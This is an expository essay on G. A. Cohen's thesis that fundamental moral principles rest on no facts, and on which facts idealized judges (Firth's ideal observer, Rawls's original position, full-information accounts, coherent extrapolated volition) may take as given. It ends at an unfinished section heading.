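# Fact-insensitive principles and the facts that idealized reflection may use

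## The question and the terms it needs

Most people hold some of their moral principles because of how the world happens to be and would drop them if the world were different. A fact-insensitive principle is one they would keep whatever the facts were. Philosophers disagree about whether the most basic moral principles are fact-insensitive. They have disagreed for longer about what an idealized judge, someone who reflects under better conditions than real people do, should take as given about human nature and the world.

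Suppose engineers ask a machine to work out what the people of some country would value after long reflection. The machine has good data on these people and enough computing power to simulate years of thought and argument. Before it starts, the engineers must decide what the simulated people will assume about themselves. In the actual country, people are partly selfish and goods are scarce. If the simulated people take both facts as settled, they will probably look for fair ways to divide things and for rules that work among people who put themselves first. If they treat the facts as open to change, they may ask whether to become less selfish or how to end the shortage, and some of those rules would be unnecessary if they succeeded. The engineers cannot avoid the choice by leaving these facts out, because simulated people who don't know what people are like will not get far in thinking about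 how they should live together.

John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971, held that the right principles for a society are those that people would choose in a fair hypothetical situation, which he called the original position. People in this position know general facts about human beings but not who they themselves are. In *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, Estlund (2016) quotes his claim that if anything justifies a conception of justice, it must be the conditions of human life as we know it.

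G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, replied in the article "Facts and Principles" (2003) and the book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) that a fact supports a principle only with the help of a further principle, and that the last principle in such a chain does not depend on any fact. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, summarized the resulting charge that Rawls took rules for regulating a society to be fundamental principles of justice.

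The proposal closest to the engineers' machine is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together.

### Principles, facts and reflection

Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, sets out the narrow meanings that Cohen's 2008 book gives "principle" and "fact". A principle is a general directive about what agents ought or ought not to do. A fact is any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Cohen set aside what philosophers sometimes call "moral facts", such as the supposed fact that cruelty is wrong. His definition still covers physics, the psychology of envy and how much grain a country grows. As Mandle pointed out in the discussion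 below his essay, it also covers facts about what people would think under better conditions. If everyone would favour equality after a thousand years of debate, that is a fact in Cohen's sense, and one can ask why it should support any principle.

A principle is fact-sensitive when someone holds it at least partly because certain facts obtain. Estlund's example is the principle that it is wrong, except in special conditions, to strike another person. People hold it partly because blows tend to hurt or injure. If human beings grew thick shells overnight and blows did neither, hitting would be less wrong, or perhaps not wrong at all. The principle that it is wrong, except in special conditions, to hurt people would still hold, though fewer acts would break it. This second principle explains why the painfulness of blows counts against hitting, but nothing about hitting explains why it is wrong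 to hurt people.

A principle is fact-insensitive when its support includes no facts. The rule against hurting clearly does not depend on the fact that hitting hurts, but it is a stronger claim that the rule depends on no facts at all. Estlund says he cannot think of a plausible fact on which it depends. However, one example does not prove Cohen's general thesis, which needs the argument about chains of principles.

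The shell example has a precedent in the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined creatures with human minds who could do each other almost no physical harm and could easily satisfy all their material needs. Hart thought their obligations to one another would be quite different from ours. Rossi (2015) recounts the example in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*. A good part of everyday morality therefore seems to be fact-sensitive, and scarcity is one of the facts it depends on.

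Constructivism is the view that principles are valid because a suitable procedure of choice or reasoning would yield them. Ronzoni and Valentini's *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism* gives Rawls's original position and Kant's Categorical Imperative as examples of such procedures, and contrasts constructivism with the view that principles are valid when they match moral facts that exist independently of any procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), the term entered moral theory with lectures by Rawls in 1980. The entry separates a normative version from a metaethical one. Normative constructivists claim that the moral principles we ought to accept are those that agents would endorse after idealized deliberation. Metaethical constructivists claim that normative truths, if there are any, are not fixed by facts independent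 of what rational agents would agree to.

Idealized reflection is the thinking that people would do under better conditions than their actual ones, used as a standard for what to value or do. In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B, so giving him box A does not help him. Computed reflection is idealized reflection specified precisely enough for a machine to simulate it or estimate its result. In Yudkowsky's version, the machine would start from knowledge about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, add other things it knows, such as where the diamond is, and work out what Fred would want.

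One way of helping Fred that Yudkowsky lists is to quietly move the diamond from box B to box A. This option illustrates the difficulty about selfishness and scarcity. A helper who concludes that Fred should have box B treats the diamond's location as an input, a fact that the reflection holds fixed. If the helper moves the diamond instead, its location is being treated as a revisable fact, one that the reflection may regard as something to change. The helper knows where the diamond is in both cases, and more knowledge would not settle whether to treat its location as fixed or revisable.

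### Four roles for a fact

The claim that a principle "depends on the facts" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement over Cohen's thesis comes from confusing them.

A fact is a ground of a principle if it is part of what makes the principle correct. For example, the fact that blows hurt is a ground of the rule against hitting.

The same fact also has a second role, as a circumstance to which people apply the rule against hurting. Someone who already accepts that rule still has to know whether this shove will hurt this person before she can tell whether the rule forbids it. A dentist whose patient has had an anaesthetic and a dentist whose patient has not are under the same principle but face different facts. Calling a principle fact-insensitive therefore does not mean that people should act on it without knowing the relevant facts. Cohen never denied this. As Bertram reads him,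 he presupposes that moral judgement consists at least partly in applying general principles to circumstances in the light of the facts. Particularists, who think that moral judgement does not work by applying general principles, therefore have less reason to care about his thesis.

Facts also serve as evidence for believing a principle. A child may come to think that hurting people is wrong after she sees her brother cry. His tears are how she found out, but hurting him would have been wrong even if she had looked away. In the discussion below Mandle's essay, the philosopher Tom Hurka drew a comparison with the law of gravity. People discover the law by watching balls fall, but the law explains why they fall, and would do so even if nobody had heard of it. On this reading, Cohen's thesis is about what makes principles true, and people can still discover principles however they can, including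 by testing them against their judgements about particular cases. Mandle was not persuaded, because he could not see how explaining why a principle is true differs from justifying belief in it. If he is right, grounding a principle and providing evidence for it are the same role in ethics. The child's case suggests that they are different roles, though a constructivist who thinks that people make principles rather than find them can more easily resist the comparison with gravity.

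Philosophers use the slogan "ought implies can" to mean that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. A man having a seizure may strike the nurse who is holding him, and it would be silly to say that he ought to have held still. Cohen accepted that facts can make a principle impossible to follow, but he denied that they thereby support any principle. In the passage that Rossi quotes, he argues that the possibility of an act is no more a reason to require it than to forbid it. People can both spare each other pain and inflict it, so ability alone does not favour the rule against hurting over its opposite. Rossi compares this to Elizabeth Anscombe's point that an order to clench your teeth presupposes that you have teeth, but your having them is no part of the reason for the order. Rossi thinks that this concedes too much to Cohen, because a fact might partly ground several incompatible principles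 at once.

The engineers' instruction to assume that people are partly selfish could involve any of these roles. Selfish choices might be weak evidence about what people value. Selfishness might be a limit, if nobody could live wholly impartially for long. It might be a condition, since the principle that nobody should go hungry would call for different institutions among selfish people than among unselfish ones. Or it might be a ground, if people's tendency to put themselves first helps make it permissible for them to do so. A designer can accept the fact in one role and reject it in another. For example, she could let the machine use selfishness to predict which institutions will feed people, but not as a reason to think that the selfish deserve more.

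### Resting on facts and operating on facts

This report uses Estlund's terms for the two roles of facts that matter most in Cohen's dispute with Rawls. A principle rests on facts when they help to make it true. It operates on facts when it gives them moral weight, so that what it requires varies with them. The rule against hitting rests on the fact that blows hurt. The rule against hurting does not rest on that fact but does operate on it. Among people like us it forbids most blows, but it would allow them among people whose shells kept blows from hurting. We can tell the two roles apart by imagining that the fact is different and checking whether the principle itself no longer holds or only its verdicts change.

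A principle can give weight to a fact without resting on it. Similarly, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit applies to temperatures, but no temperature makes the formula correct. The rule against hurting amounts to a conditional: if an act would hurt someone, this counts against the act. A person could accept that conditional before learning which acts hurt, or whether any do. Estlund holds that every normative principle operates on facts in this way, since each one settles which facts matter and how. If so, to demand principles that don't operate on facts is to demand something that isn't a principle. Cohen's thesis concerns only what principles rest on, not whether they operate on facts.

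Estlund finds the same structure in a problem that goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Suppose that murder is wrong because God forbids it. Then there is a deeper principle that it is wrong to disobey God, whatever God commands, and no particular command makes that principle true. Estlund says similar reasoning applies to any view on which the outcome of some procedure settles what is right. An instruction to act on the result of a computed reflection fits this description. The fact that the simulated people reach a certain conclusion determines what the instruction requires, but something other than that fact has to explain why anyone should act on their conclusion.

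### Two separate questions

*On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* reports that Cohen took the dominant view among political philosophers to be that fundamental principles rest on facts, with facts about human psychology as a typical case. Cohen's own thesis that fundamental principles rest on no facts may not settle which facts people should hold fixed when they reflect on justice. Even if the thesis is true, it may not follow that they should ignore facts such as selfishness and scarcity.

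That does not follow, as Estlund's treatment of Rawls shows. A follower of Rawls can accept Cohen's whole argument and offer as her fundamental principle that institutions ought to meet whatever principles people would choose in the original position in light of the facts, whatever the facts are. Estlund calls this the unearthed Rawlsian principle. It does not rest on facts about human motives or about nature, yet it leaves the content of Rawls's principles of justice unchanged, as Cohen acknowledged. The choosers still know what people are like, and this knowledge still shapes what they choose. Cohen objected to that influence, but he needed separate arguments about whether considerations such as efficiency belong to justice.

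The engineers are in the same position. One team might adopt the principle that the machine should act on what people would endorse if they reflected while taking their present motives as given. Another might want it to act on what people would endorse if they also reflected on which motives to have. Neither principle rests on the fact that people are selfish, and both could hold even if people were selfless. But the two machines might recommend very different societies.

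Rejecting Cohen's thesis would not settle which facts belong in the procedure either. Ronzoni and Valentini compare Rawls with Onora O'Neill, a constructivist who stays closer to Kant. Both build facts into their procedures, but they choose very different ones. Rawls's choosers know about characteristic human motives, patterns of moral development and much else in the social sciences. O'Neill assumes little more than that several agents with limited rationality and independence have to deal with one another. A procedure may also hold fixed something that is not a fact. Estlund observes that Rawls's choosers are to assume, falsely, that everyone will fully comply with the principles they pick.

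Cohen's thesis does imply that designers who let selfishness count for something should be able to name the principle that gives it this weight. Saying that selfishness was in the data does not name one. The need for a principle is most pressing with what Estlund calls bad facts, those that are themselves moral failings. A country's bigotry, for example, may be well documented. If an arrangement would cost too much only because bigots would obstruct it, a procedure that rejects it on grounds of cost has arguably given in to the bigots, even if cost is otherwise a good consideration of justice. Estlund raises this objection to the original position and leaves it open.

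## What earlier theories let an idealized judge know, 1952 to 2005

By the time Cohen published "Facts and Principles" in 2003, philosophers had spent half a century describing idealized judges and deciding what they know. The American moral philosopher Roderick Firth imagined a judge who knows every fact outside ethics. Rawls's parties do not know whose interests they represent, and they hold at least one false belief.

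Most of these theorists wanted morality, or a person's good, to depend on human attitudes, but not on whatever attitudes people happen to have. A blog post, *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), gives the usual reason. Suppose an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. Then you cannot be mistaken about what is wrong for you, so you cannot make moral progress, and there is no point in reflecting. A theorist can allow for mistakes by appealing to the attitudes of someone better placed than you. She then has to say what "better placed" means, and much of the answer concerns which facts that person knows.

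### Firth's ideal observer

Firth argued in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. A summary on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, lists Adam Smith and David Hume as earlier defenders of the idea and gives six conditions that Firth's observer must meet.

The observer is omniscient about non-moral facts. People often withdraw a moral judgement when they find out what really happened, and an observer who knows all the non-moral facts has none left to find out. The restriction to non-moral facts keeps the analysis from being circular. If the observer had to know that lying is wrong before he disapproved of it, his disapproval could not explain what it is for lying to be wrong. Giving him all the non-moral facts also means that the theorist doesn't have to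 choose among them. If the observer knew only the relevant facts, the theorist would have to say which facts are relevant to the wrongness of a lie, and that is already a moral question.

Firth's judge is also omnipercipient, meaning he imagines every fact as vividly as if he were perceiving it. A minister can read that a famine has killed forty thousand people and feel little, because he has not pictured it. Firth did not want his judge's reactions to depend on such a lack of imagination.

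Two further conditions make the observer impartial. He is disinterested, so he has no personal stake in what happens, and dispassionate, so jealousy or love for a particular person does not sway him. He is also consistent, because a judge who approved of an act one day and disapproved of it the next would be no use as a standard. In all other respects he is a normal human being.

Firth's theory needs the requirement of normality because knowledge alone will not make anyone disapprove of anything. The observer must also have feelings, and Firth gave him ordinary human ones, except those that are selfish or partisan. Human psychology therefore enters the theory twice, since the observer knows the facts about it and some of those facts are also true of him and shape his verdicts. If people normally felt nothing at the pain of animals, a normal observer presumably would feel nothing either, however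 vividly he pictured it.

The six conditions don't guarantee that all ideal observers would agree. Firth's definition refers to any ideal observer, so if one approved of capital punishment and another disapproved, capital punishment would be neither right nor wrong. Critics have also doubted that ordinary people can tell how an omniscient being would feel about anything. In *Ethical Theory* (1959), Richard Brandt used a similar figure more modestly, mainly as a standard for when moral judgements are correct rather than to explain what moral words mean.

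### What Rawls's parties know

Rawls sought impartiality by restricting what the parties know rather than by removing their interests, as Firth had done with an observer who knows who everyone is. As Estlund describes the original position, each party represents one client and wants only the best for that client, but does not know which member of society the client is. Rawls called this restriction the veil of ignorance. It hides the client's class, talents, plans and attitude to risk, as well as how rich or developed the society is.

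Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people keep their general knowledge of economics, psychology and politics. According to *Rawls' New Methodology* (1990), the theory attracted many readers because it promised an Archimedean point, a standpoint for judging societies that Kant and Sidgwick had also looked for. One would find the principles of justice by working out what rational agents would choose under moderate scarcity if their situation forced them to be impartial and they knew as much as anyone does about people and societies in general.

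Scarcity belongs in that description because Rawls, following Hume, counted it among the circumstances of justice, the conditions under which people need principles for sharing things out. In these circumstances, people live side by side, nobody is strong enough to dominate all the others, and goods are moderately scarce. People also have different aims and make conflicting claims. The scarcity has to be moderate because nobody would need a rule for dividing unlimited bread, and no rule would hold in a bad enough famine. Rawls let the parties know that their society is in these circumstances, though he hid almost everything else particular to it. They therefore take scarcity as given when they choose principles, and do not decide whether it should continue.

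The parties must also take account of the strains of commitment, Rawls's term for how hard people would find it to keep the agreement. Because the agreement is final, a party may not accept a principle that some people would find intolerable in the hope that her client will not be one of them. A general fact about human motives can therefore rule out a principle directly. Suppose that a principle allowed a society to enslave one person in a hundred whenever this raised total welfare. A party who knows some psychology will expect the enslaved people to repudiate the agreement, and she cannot promise in good faith that her client will keep it, because her client may be one of them.

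Rawls deliberately has the parties assume, falsely, that everyone will comply with the principles they choose, so that they can compare the principles themselves. A party who expected widespread cheating might choose principles more for how easily they could be policed than for how fairly they divided shares. Rawls left punishment and other responses to injustice for a later part of the theory. Because of what he calls the strains of commitment, however, the parties may assume compliance only with principles that people are capable of following.

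In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls saw no objection to first principles that depend on the general facts of economics and psychology. Some philosophers wanted first principles to hold in every possible world and to take no contingent facts for granted. Rawls answered that this would turn moral philosophy into the "ethics of creation", the reflections of a god deciding which world to make, who can choose even the laws of nature. He suspected that this subject is beyond human understanding. He also argued that people who knew nothing about themselves or their world would be unable to choose, because a problem of choice is well defined only when natural laws and other constraints narrow the alternatives and the choosers already have some inclinations.

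The argument about choice shows that the parties need some facts, but not that those facts must be the actual ones. If Rawls had told the parties that people are far more generous than they really are, their problem would have been just as well defined. He must have had another reason for preferring the actual facts, presumably that he wanted principles for societies of people like us.

Rawls (1980) returned to the normative status of facts in *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, where he set out the Kantian roots of his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* notes that his account of constructivism there implies that certain facts get their normative status only from prior principles and from still more fundamental procedures. On this view, the rarity of a surgeon's skill would count in favour of paying her more only if principles from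 the procedure gave it that weight. The general facts that the parties reason from are different, because the procedure cannot yield any principles without them.

### How a motive changes the choice

An invented example will show what difference a single general fact can make. A society has two equally large groups, the talented and the rest, and each outcome is written as a pair of incomes, with the talented first. Under equal pay everyone earns 10, so the outcome is (10, 10). The talented will work harder only if they are paid more. If they are, they produce enough for both groups to gain, and the outcome is (20, 12).

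Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities in income only if they are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. It favours (20, 12) over (10, 10), because the rest then get 12 instead of 10. A principle of strict equality would keep everyone at 10. A party behind the veil knows how talented people behave but not whether her client is one of them. She has reason to prefer the difference principle, because the least her client can get under it is 12.

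If only the motive changes, so that the talented would work just as hard for equal pay, the two groups could share the same total of 32 as (16, 16). Someone who only added up incomes would rank this equal to (20, 12). The difference principle favours (16, 16) because the worse-off group gets 16 instead of 12, and strict equality favours it too, so the party has lost her reason for preferring one of these two principles.

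In Estlund's terms, the difference principle operates on the motive, since it favours unequal pay among people who insist on unequal pay and equal pay among people who do not. The party also relied partly on this motive when she chose the principle, because she preferred it to strict equality for the expected gain from incentives. Cohen objected to Rawls taking the motive as given, even among talented people who claim to accept the difference principle.

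How much the rest gain also depends on the size of the pay gap. Let g be the smallest difference in pay for which the talented will work hard, so that the division is (16 + g/2, 16 − g/2), or (20, 12) when g = 8. The rest do better than the 10 they would get under strict equality as long as g is less than 12. Their advantage is 6 − g/2, so it shrinks as the talented require a larger gap. It is close to 6 when g is just above zero, but there is no advantage when g is zero, because the talented then work hard under strict equality and everyone gets 16.

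A defender of Rawls can reply that the party never needed to know about the motive. The difference principle compares divisions that include any equal division a society could achieve, so it cannot leave the worst-off group with less than strict equality would, whatever people's motives are. A party who cared only about that group's income could work this out without any psychology. But this shows only that the difference principle does no worse than equality. The party needs the fact about incentives to know that it does better. If the two principles tied, she might choose equality for its simplicity, or because unequal pay causes resentment.

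### Full information about one's own good

Rawls allowed far more information when his subject was a single person's good. In *A Theory of Justice* he identified that good with the plan the person would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what carrying out each plan would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Rawls, Henry Sidgwick, Brandt and Peter Railton among the many philosophers who have endorsed or developed such full-information accounts.

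The theorist imagines the actual person with complete information about the world and about what her possible lives would be like. On this view, the preferences she would then have, or some of them, determine what is good for her. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under that test, if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for itself, leaving morality aside, that one contributes more to her well-being.

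Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains the appeal of these theories with three cases. He is thirsty, but he would no longer want the glass in front of him if he learned that it held poison. He wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. His wish to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would weaken if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case, the new information seems to improve his desire.

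Brandt turned this into a test of desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called the procedure cognitive psychotherapy, though it is not tied to any school of therapy. The person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at appropriate moments, and sees which desires survive. Only facts and logic may influence the result. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor offered a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

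A fully informed person may want things that would be useless to her actual self, or have no use for things her actual self needs. A LessWrong article co-written by crazy88 points out that someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and so has no desire to look it up. Railton (1986) dealt with this by making the informed self an adviser. For him, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Rosati (1995) called the views of Rawls, Brandt and Railton "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

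These theorists start with a person's existing character and desires, correct all her false beliefs, and change these desires and traits only where the information would change them. If a selfish man learned everything and stayed selfish, his good would depend on what his fully informed, still selfish self would want for him.

### Can one judge take in every life?

Velleman objected to treating "full information" as simply having all the facts. A person can take in a fact only in some form, he argued, and different forms can affect desires differently. The professor could study a table of average temperatures in Los Angeles or imagine an afternoon on the beach in January. Both represent the weather accurately, but one may move him much more than the other. Telling him to be as vivid as possible does not help him choose between vivid pictures of the beach and of the traffic.

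The order in which someone takes in the facts can matter too. Sobel, who defended informed desires in 2009, had attacked full-information accounts in a 1994 article, using the first kiss as one example. A judge comparing all the first kisses a person might have had would need to experience each one. But after several, she can no longer find out what another would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone. More generally, Sobel held that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make her unable to experience another without bias.

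An obvious repair is to make the judge forget each life before she lives the next, so that the earlier life doesn't influence the later one. In this amnesia model, which crazy88 and his co-author summarize, her memories return once she has lived all the lives, and she then compares those lives. Sobel thought this was the most plausible way to give a judge the experience she needs, but he did not think it would work. Suddenly remembering a life alongside all the others may be very unlike living it, so she might misjudge what she remembers. The process might also drive her insane. A theorist could stipulate that she stays sane, but a judge who could stay sane through this may be too unlike the actual person to set a standard for that person.

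Sobel raised two more difficulties about whether the judge can speak for the actual person. First, a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different possible informed self for each moment of her life, and these selves may disagree. Choosing the informed self of one moment would be arbitrary, and combining them all requires a way to weigh their verdicts against each other. Second, a judge who has known the best possible lives might decide that the actual person is so limited that she would be better off dead. We might think the same about ourselves after an accident that left us with severe mental damage, and comparing that later life with our earlier one might make us judge it unfairly.

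Murphy (1999) quotes the general claim behind Sobel's cases, that the limitations a full-information theorist idealizes away play a fundamental part in shaping our capacity to value things. Murphy notes that this resembles a complaint by critics of Rawls such as Michael Sandel, who thought that Rawls's choosers were too abstract and too cut off from the particular contexts that make decisions possible. Critics doubt that either Rawls's choosers or Sobel's judge is still enough like a person to choose for one, even though Rawls's choosers know very little about their own lives and Sobel's judge knows everything about hers.

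Rosati's main objection was the distance between the actual and idealized selves. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how this makes the friends feel, her idealized adviser must empathize with them. But if she has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want her to.

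Rosati also doubted that such an adviser is possible. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change the chooser's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding whether to develop or stifle certain sensibilities. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replied that Rosati had shown only that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it could not exist.

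He also suggested a way around Rosati's arguments, which apply to accounts on which the adviser knows everything about the options. If "full information" meant only everything that this particular person is capable of knowing, the adviser could remain recognizably her, and Norlin thought Rosati might accept the result. But limiting the information has its own problems. gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong survey of the debate, quotes Loeb's objection that if only the science of a person's own day counted, her good would depend, implausibly, on what people at the time had found out.

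In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers another of Rosati's arguments. Rosati held that full-information theorists identify a person with her current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are themselves part of her motivational system. A woman who lacks empathy but wishes she had more would then have some reason to listen to an adviser who has it. This reply does not help with a woman who has no such wish, who is the harder case for the theory.

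Other defenders deny that the judge must live the lives. According to gwern, Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 dissertation that the judge could assess a life accurately without adopting its viewpoint, because he did not see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. In a 2006 thesis, Stephen Campbell had a judge compare lives in pairs, with points to break ties, and accepted a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise.

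gwern's own criticism is that Sobel's argument depends on a judge who never makes mistakes. Suppose that a bomb will go off if a certain computer program ever stops, and that nobody can work out whether it will. A utilitarian would be as stuck as anyone else, so a demand for infallibility would count against every moral theory. One commenter on the survey, torekp, also questioned the demand for a complete ranking of lives. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her.

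The article co-written by crazy88 applies a similar idea to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Following a proposal by Nick Bostrom, it describes a machine that simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade with one another as a parliament. This gives the different selves a way to settle their disagreements without amnesia. But no member has lived every life, so the members may misjudge some lives, and if most of the possible selves were mad, a random selection might produce a mad parliament. The article treats this kind of error as more tolerable for a machine, which needs only a reasonably accurate estimate of what is of value to the person, than for a philosopher who defines value by the verdict of an idealized self and so needs a clear answer in every case.

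### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) argues against theorists who define value by idealized responses. The argument relies on the idea that an estimate can be inaccurate only if there is something for it to estimate. Sobel quotes Enoch's example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to keep the battery charged, because the time does not depend on the watch, and the watch tracks it only when it works properly. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery could not make the watch wrong, and you would not have this reason to replace it.

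Full-information theorists usually hold that a person's informed desires make things good for her, rather than merely detecting what is good. Enoch argued that this puts the theorists in the position of someone whose watch determines the time, so they need a reason other than accuracy for improving the desires before consulting them.

Enoch considered several possible reasons for idealizing, including that informed desires yield more plausible results than actual desires. He granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that one could construct many theories with plausible results and that a good theory needs further support. This reply also applies to the argument in *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* if its only reason for making room for mistakes is that we already believe people make them.

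The philosopher David Lewis had appealed to ordinary practice, which suggests another possible reason. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it fully, and we trust our desires more once we have. Enoch argued that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to detect. He conceded that a theorist who openly revises the ordinary understanding of value can escape this argument. Sobel points out that this concession considerably weakens Enoch's challenge, since Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories in that spirit.

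Sobel's main reply is that the judge has independent facts to get right, namely what the options are like. Suppose researchers want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. They clean her palate between samples, vary the order and make sure that toothpaste doesn't affect the first taste. They need no view about which flavour she ought to like, because they only want her to respond to the ice cream itself. Similarly, a man who wants to marry his high-school sweetheart, and does not know that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as he falsely imagines it. A subjectivist, who thinks that a person's desires ground her good, has reason to give more authority to desires that respond to what their objects are really like.

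Sobel also rejects Enoch's assumption that subjectivists should begin with actual desires and need a special justification for departing from them. Railton wanted an account on which a person's good is not alien to her. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it is not alienated from it in any troubling way. Visitors to a town ask residents with similar tastes which restaurants are good. It would be odd for a visitor to refuse to ask on the grounds that he does not yet have the desires he would form after hearing the answer.

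By this reply's test, an idealized judge should have the facts that help her understand what she would be choosing. The reply also depends heavily on what Sobel, borrowing from Sidgwick, calls a perfect forecast, which is an accurate grasp of what each option would be like, emotionally as well as intellectually. Sobel admits that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it cannot guarantee such a forecast. In 1994 he had argued that it is hard to see how anyone could have one for every possible life. His answer to Enoch is therefore convincing for choices of ice cream and restaurants, but less so for choices between whole lives.

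Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, takes a more cautious approach. He gives authority to a person's actual intrinsic desires, meaning her desires for things for their own sake, and uses information only to find out what would satisfy them. The man with the glass of poison keeps his desire to quench his thirst and learns only that this glass will not do it. Enoch replied that Hubin, too, must explain why some actual desires count and others do not. In a talk on the debate, Dorsey argued that both critics and defenders had overlooked how many roles idealization can play. He thinks subjectivism itself requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists have thought.

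Norlin's earlier comparison of informed-desire views with an account of colour suggests another answer. On that account, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. A theorist of colour can specify daylight and normal eyesight even if nothing is yellow apart from how things look to people. So one can specify good conditions for a response without supposing that the response detects something independent. One still has to explain why those conditions are the right ones, which is harder for a person's good than for colour.

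Enoch's question also applies to the original position, and Sobel's answer does not help there. The veil of ignorance makes the parties worse at foreseeing what life will be like for their own clients, and the assumption of full compliance gives them a false belief about everyone else. Rawls hid the particular facts for a different reason, which is that it would be unfair for people who knew their own advantages to choose the principles. That is a good reason but a moral one, and the parties did not choose it. Rawls built fairness into the procedure before they had any facts to reason from.

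## Cohen's argument that principles do not finally rest on facts, from 2003

In the original position, a moral idea about fairness determined which facts the parties could use. Cohen (2003) argued in *Facts and principles* that, similarly, whenever people base a moral principle on facts, those facts matter because of a further principle, which the people may never have put into words. He presented the argument as the prelude to a longer study, "Rescuing Justice from Constructivism", and a revised version became the sixth chapter of his 2008 book.

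### The promise example

Suppose a woman believes that people should keep their promises. When a friend asks why, she says that people can pursue their projects only if others keep promises to them. A builder, for example, cannot plan a house around timber that may never arrive. The friend grants this but asks why it counts in favour of keeping promises. Someone who wanted other people's projects to fail could accept the same fact and treat it as a reason to break promises. The woman answers that we should help people to pursue their projects. This principle explains why the fact matters to her. If promises made no difference to anyone's projects, she would lose this reason for keeping them, but she could still believe that we should help people to pursue their projects.

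She may hold the principle about projects because of another fact, such as that pursuing their projects makes people happy. The friend can ask why that matters too, and she may say that we should promote happiness. She could still believe this if she learned that projects mostly make people miserable, although she would then want to discourage people from pursuing them. If no further fact is her reason for promoting happiness, the friend has reached a principle that rests on no facts.

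Daniel Kofman, who taught a seminar with Cohen at Oxford and thinks the thesis is wrong, gives the example a different ending in *How Insensitive* (2012). In his version, the woman helps people with their projects because this shows respect for rational beings who can plan their lives, and the questions end with the principle that we should respect such beings. So two people can agree about promises, and about why promises matter to projects, and still hold quite different fundamental principles.

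According to Kofman, Cohen expected the questions to end after a few steps, perhaps five. Some everyday rules may need only one step. For example, people should turn off the lights when they leave a room because lighting an empty room wastes electricity, and waste is wrong. Someone could believe that waste is wrong even if they lived in a world where nobody wasted anything.

### The premises and their support

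As Mandle sets it out, Cohen's argument has three premises:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation invokes or implies a more ultimate principle, and someone could remain committed to that principle while denying the fact.
3. The series of explanations does not go on forever.

Cohen concluded that every fact-sensitive principle rests on a fact-insensitive one. His first premise is that whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does. This applies a general claim he considered self-evident, that there is always an explanation of why a ground supports what it supports. His second premise is that the explanation involves a more ultimate principle, and he defended it by challenging doubters to find a credible and satisfying explanation that does not.

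Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, defends the thesis but does not find these supports especially compelling. Following the political philosopher David Miller, he offers a logical argument instead. Suppose we cannot maximize utility, roughly people's total welfare, while people are selfish. This fact alone implies nothing about what selfish people should do. If we add that people should maximize utility, it follows that selfish people should take steps to become less selfish. The added premise has to be a principle, because only a principle can connect the fact to a conclusion about what people should do.

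This makes the second premise easier to accept, but it assumes that a fact supports a principle only as part of an argument with no gaps. Dark clouds are a reason to expect rain even though they do not entail it. A critic could say that facts support principles in the same way, without any missing premise. Johannsen allows that the completed argument may be inductive, but he thinks that a principle must complete it.

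Cohen gave three reasons for thinking that the explanations end. He found it implausible that anyone could credibly keep asking and answering such questions forever. An endless series would also require infinitely many principles, each explained by the next, and he thought few people would believe in so many. Finally, a person who could never finish explaining why she holds a principle would not really know why she holds it.

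### Free of one fact or free of all

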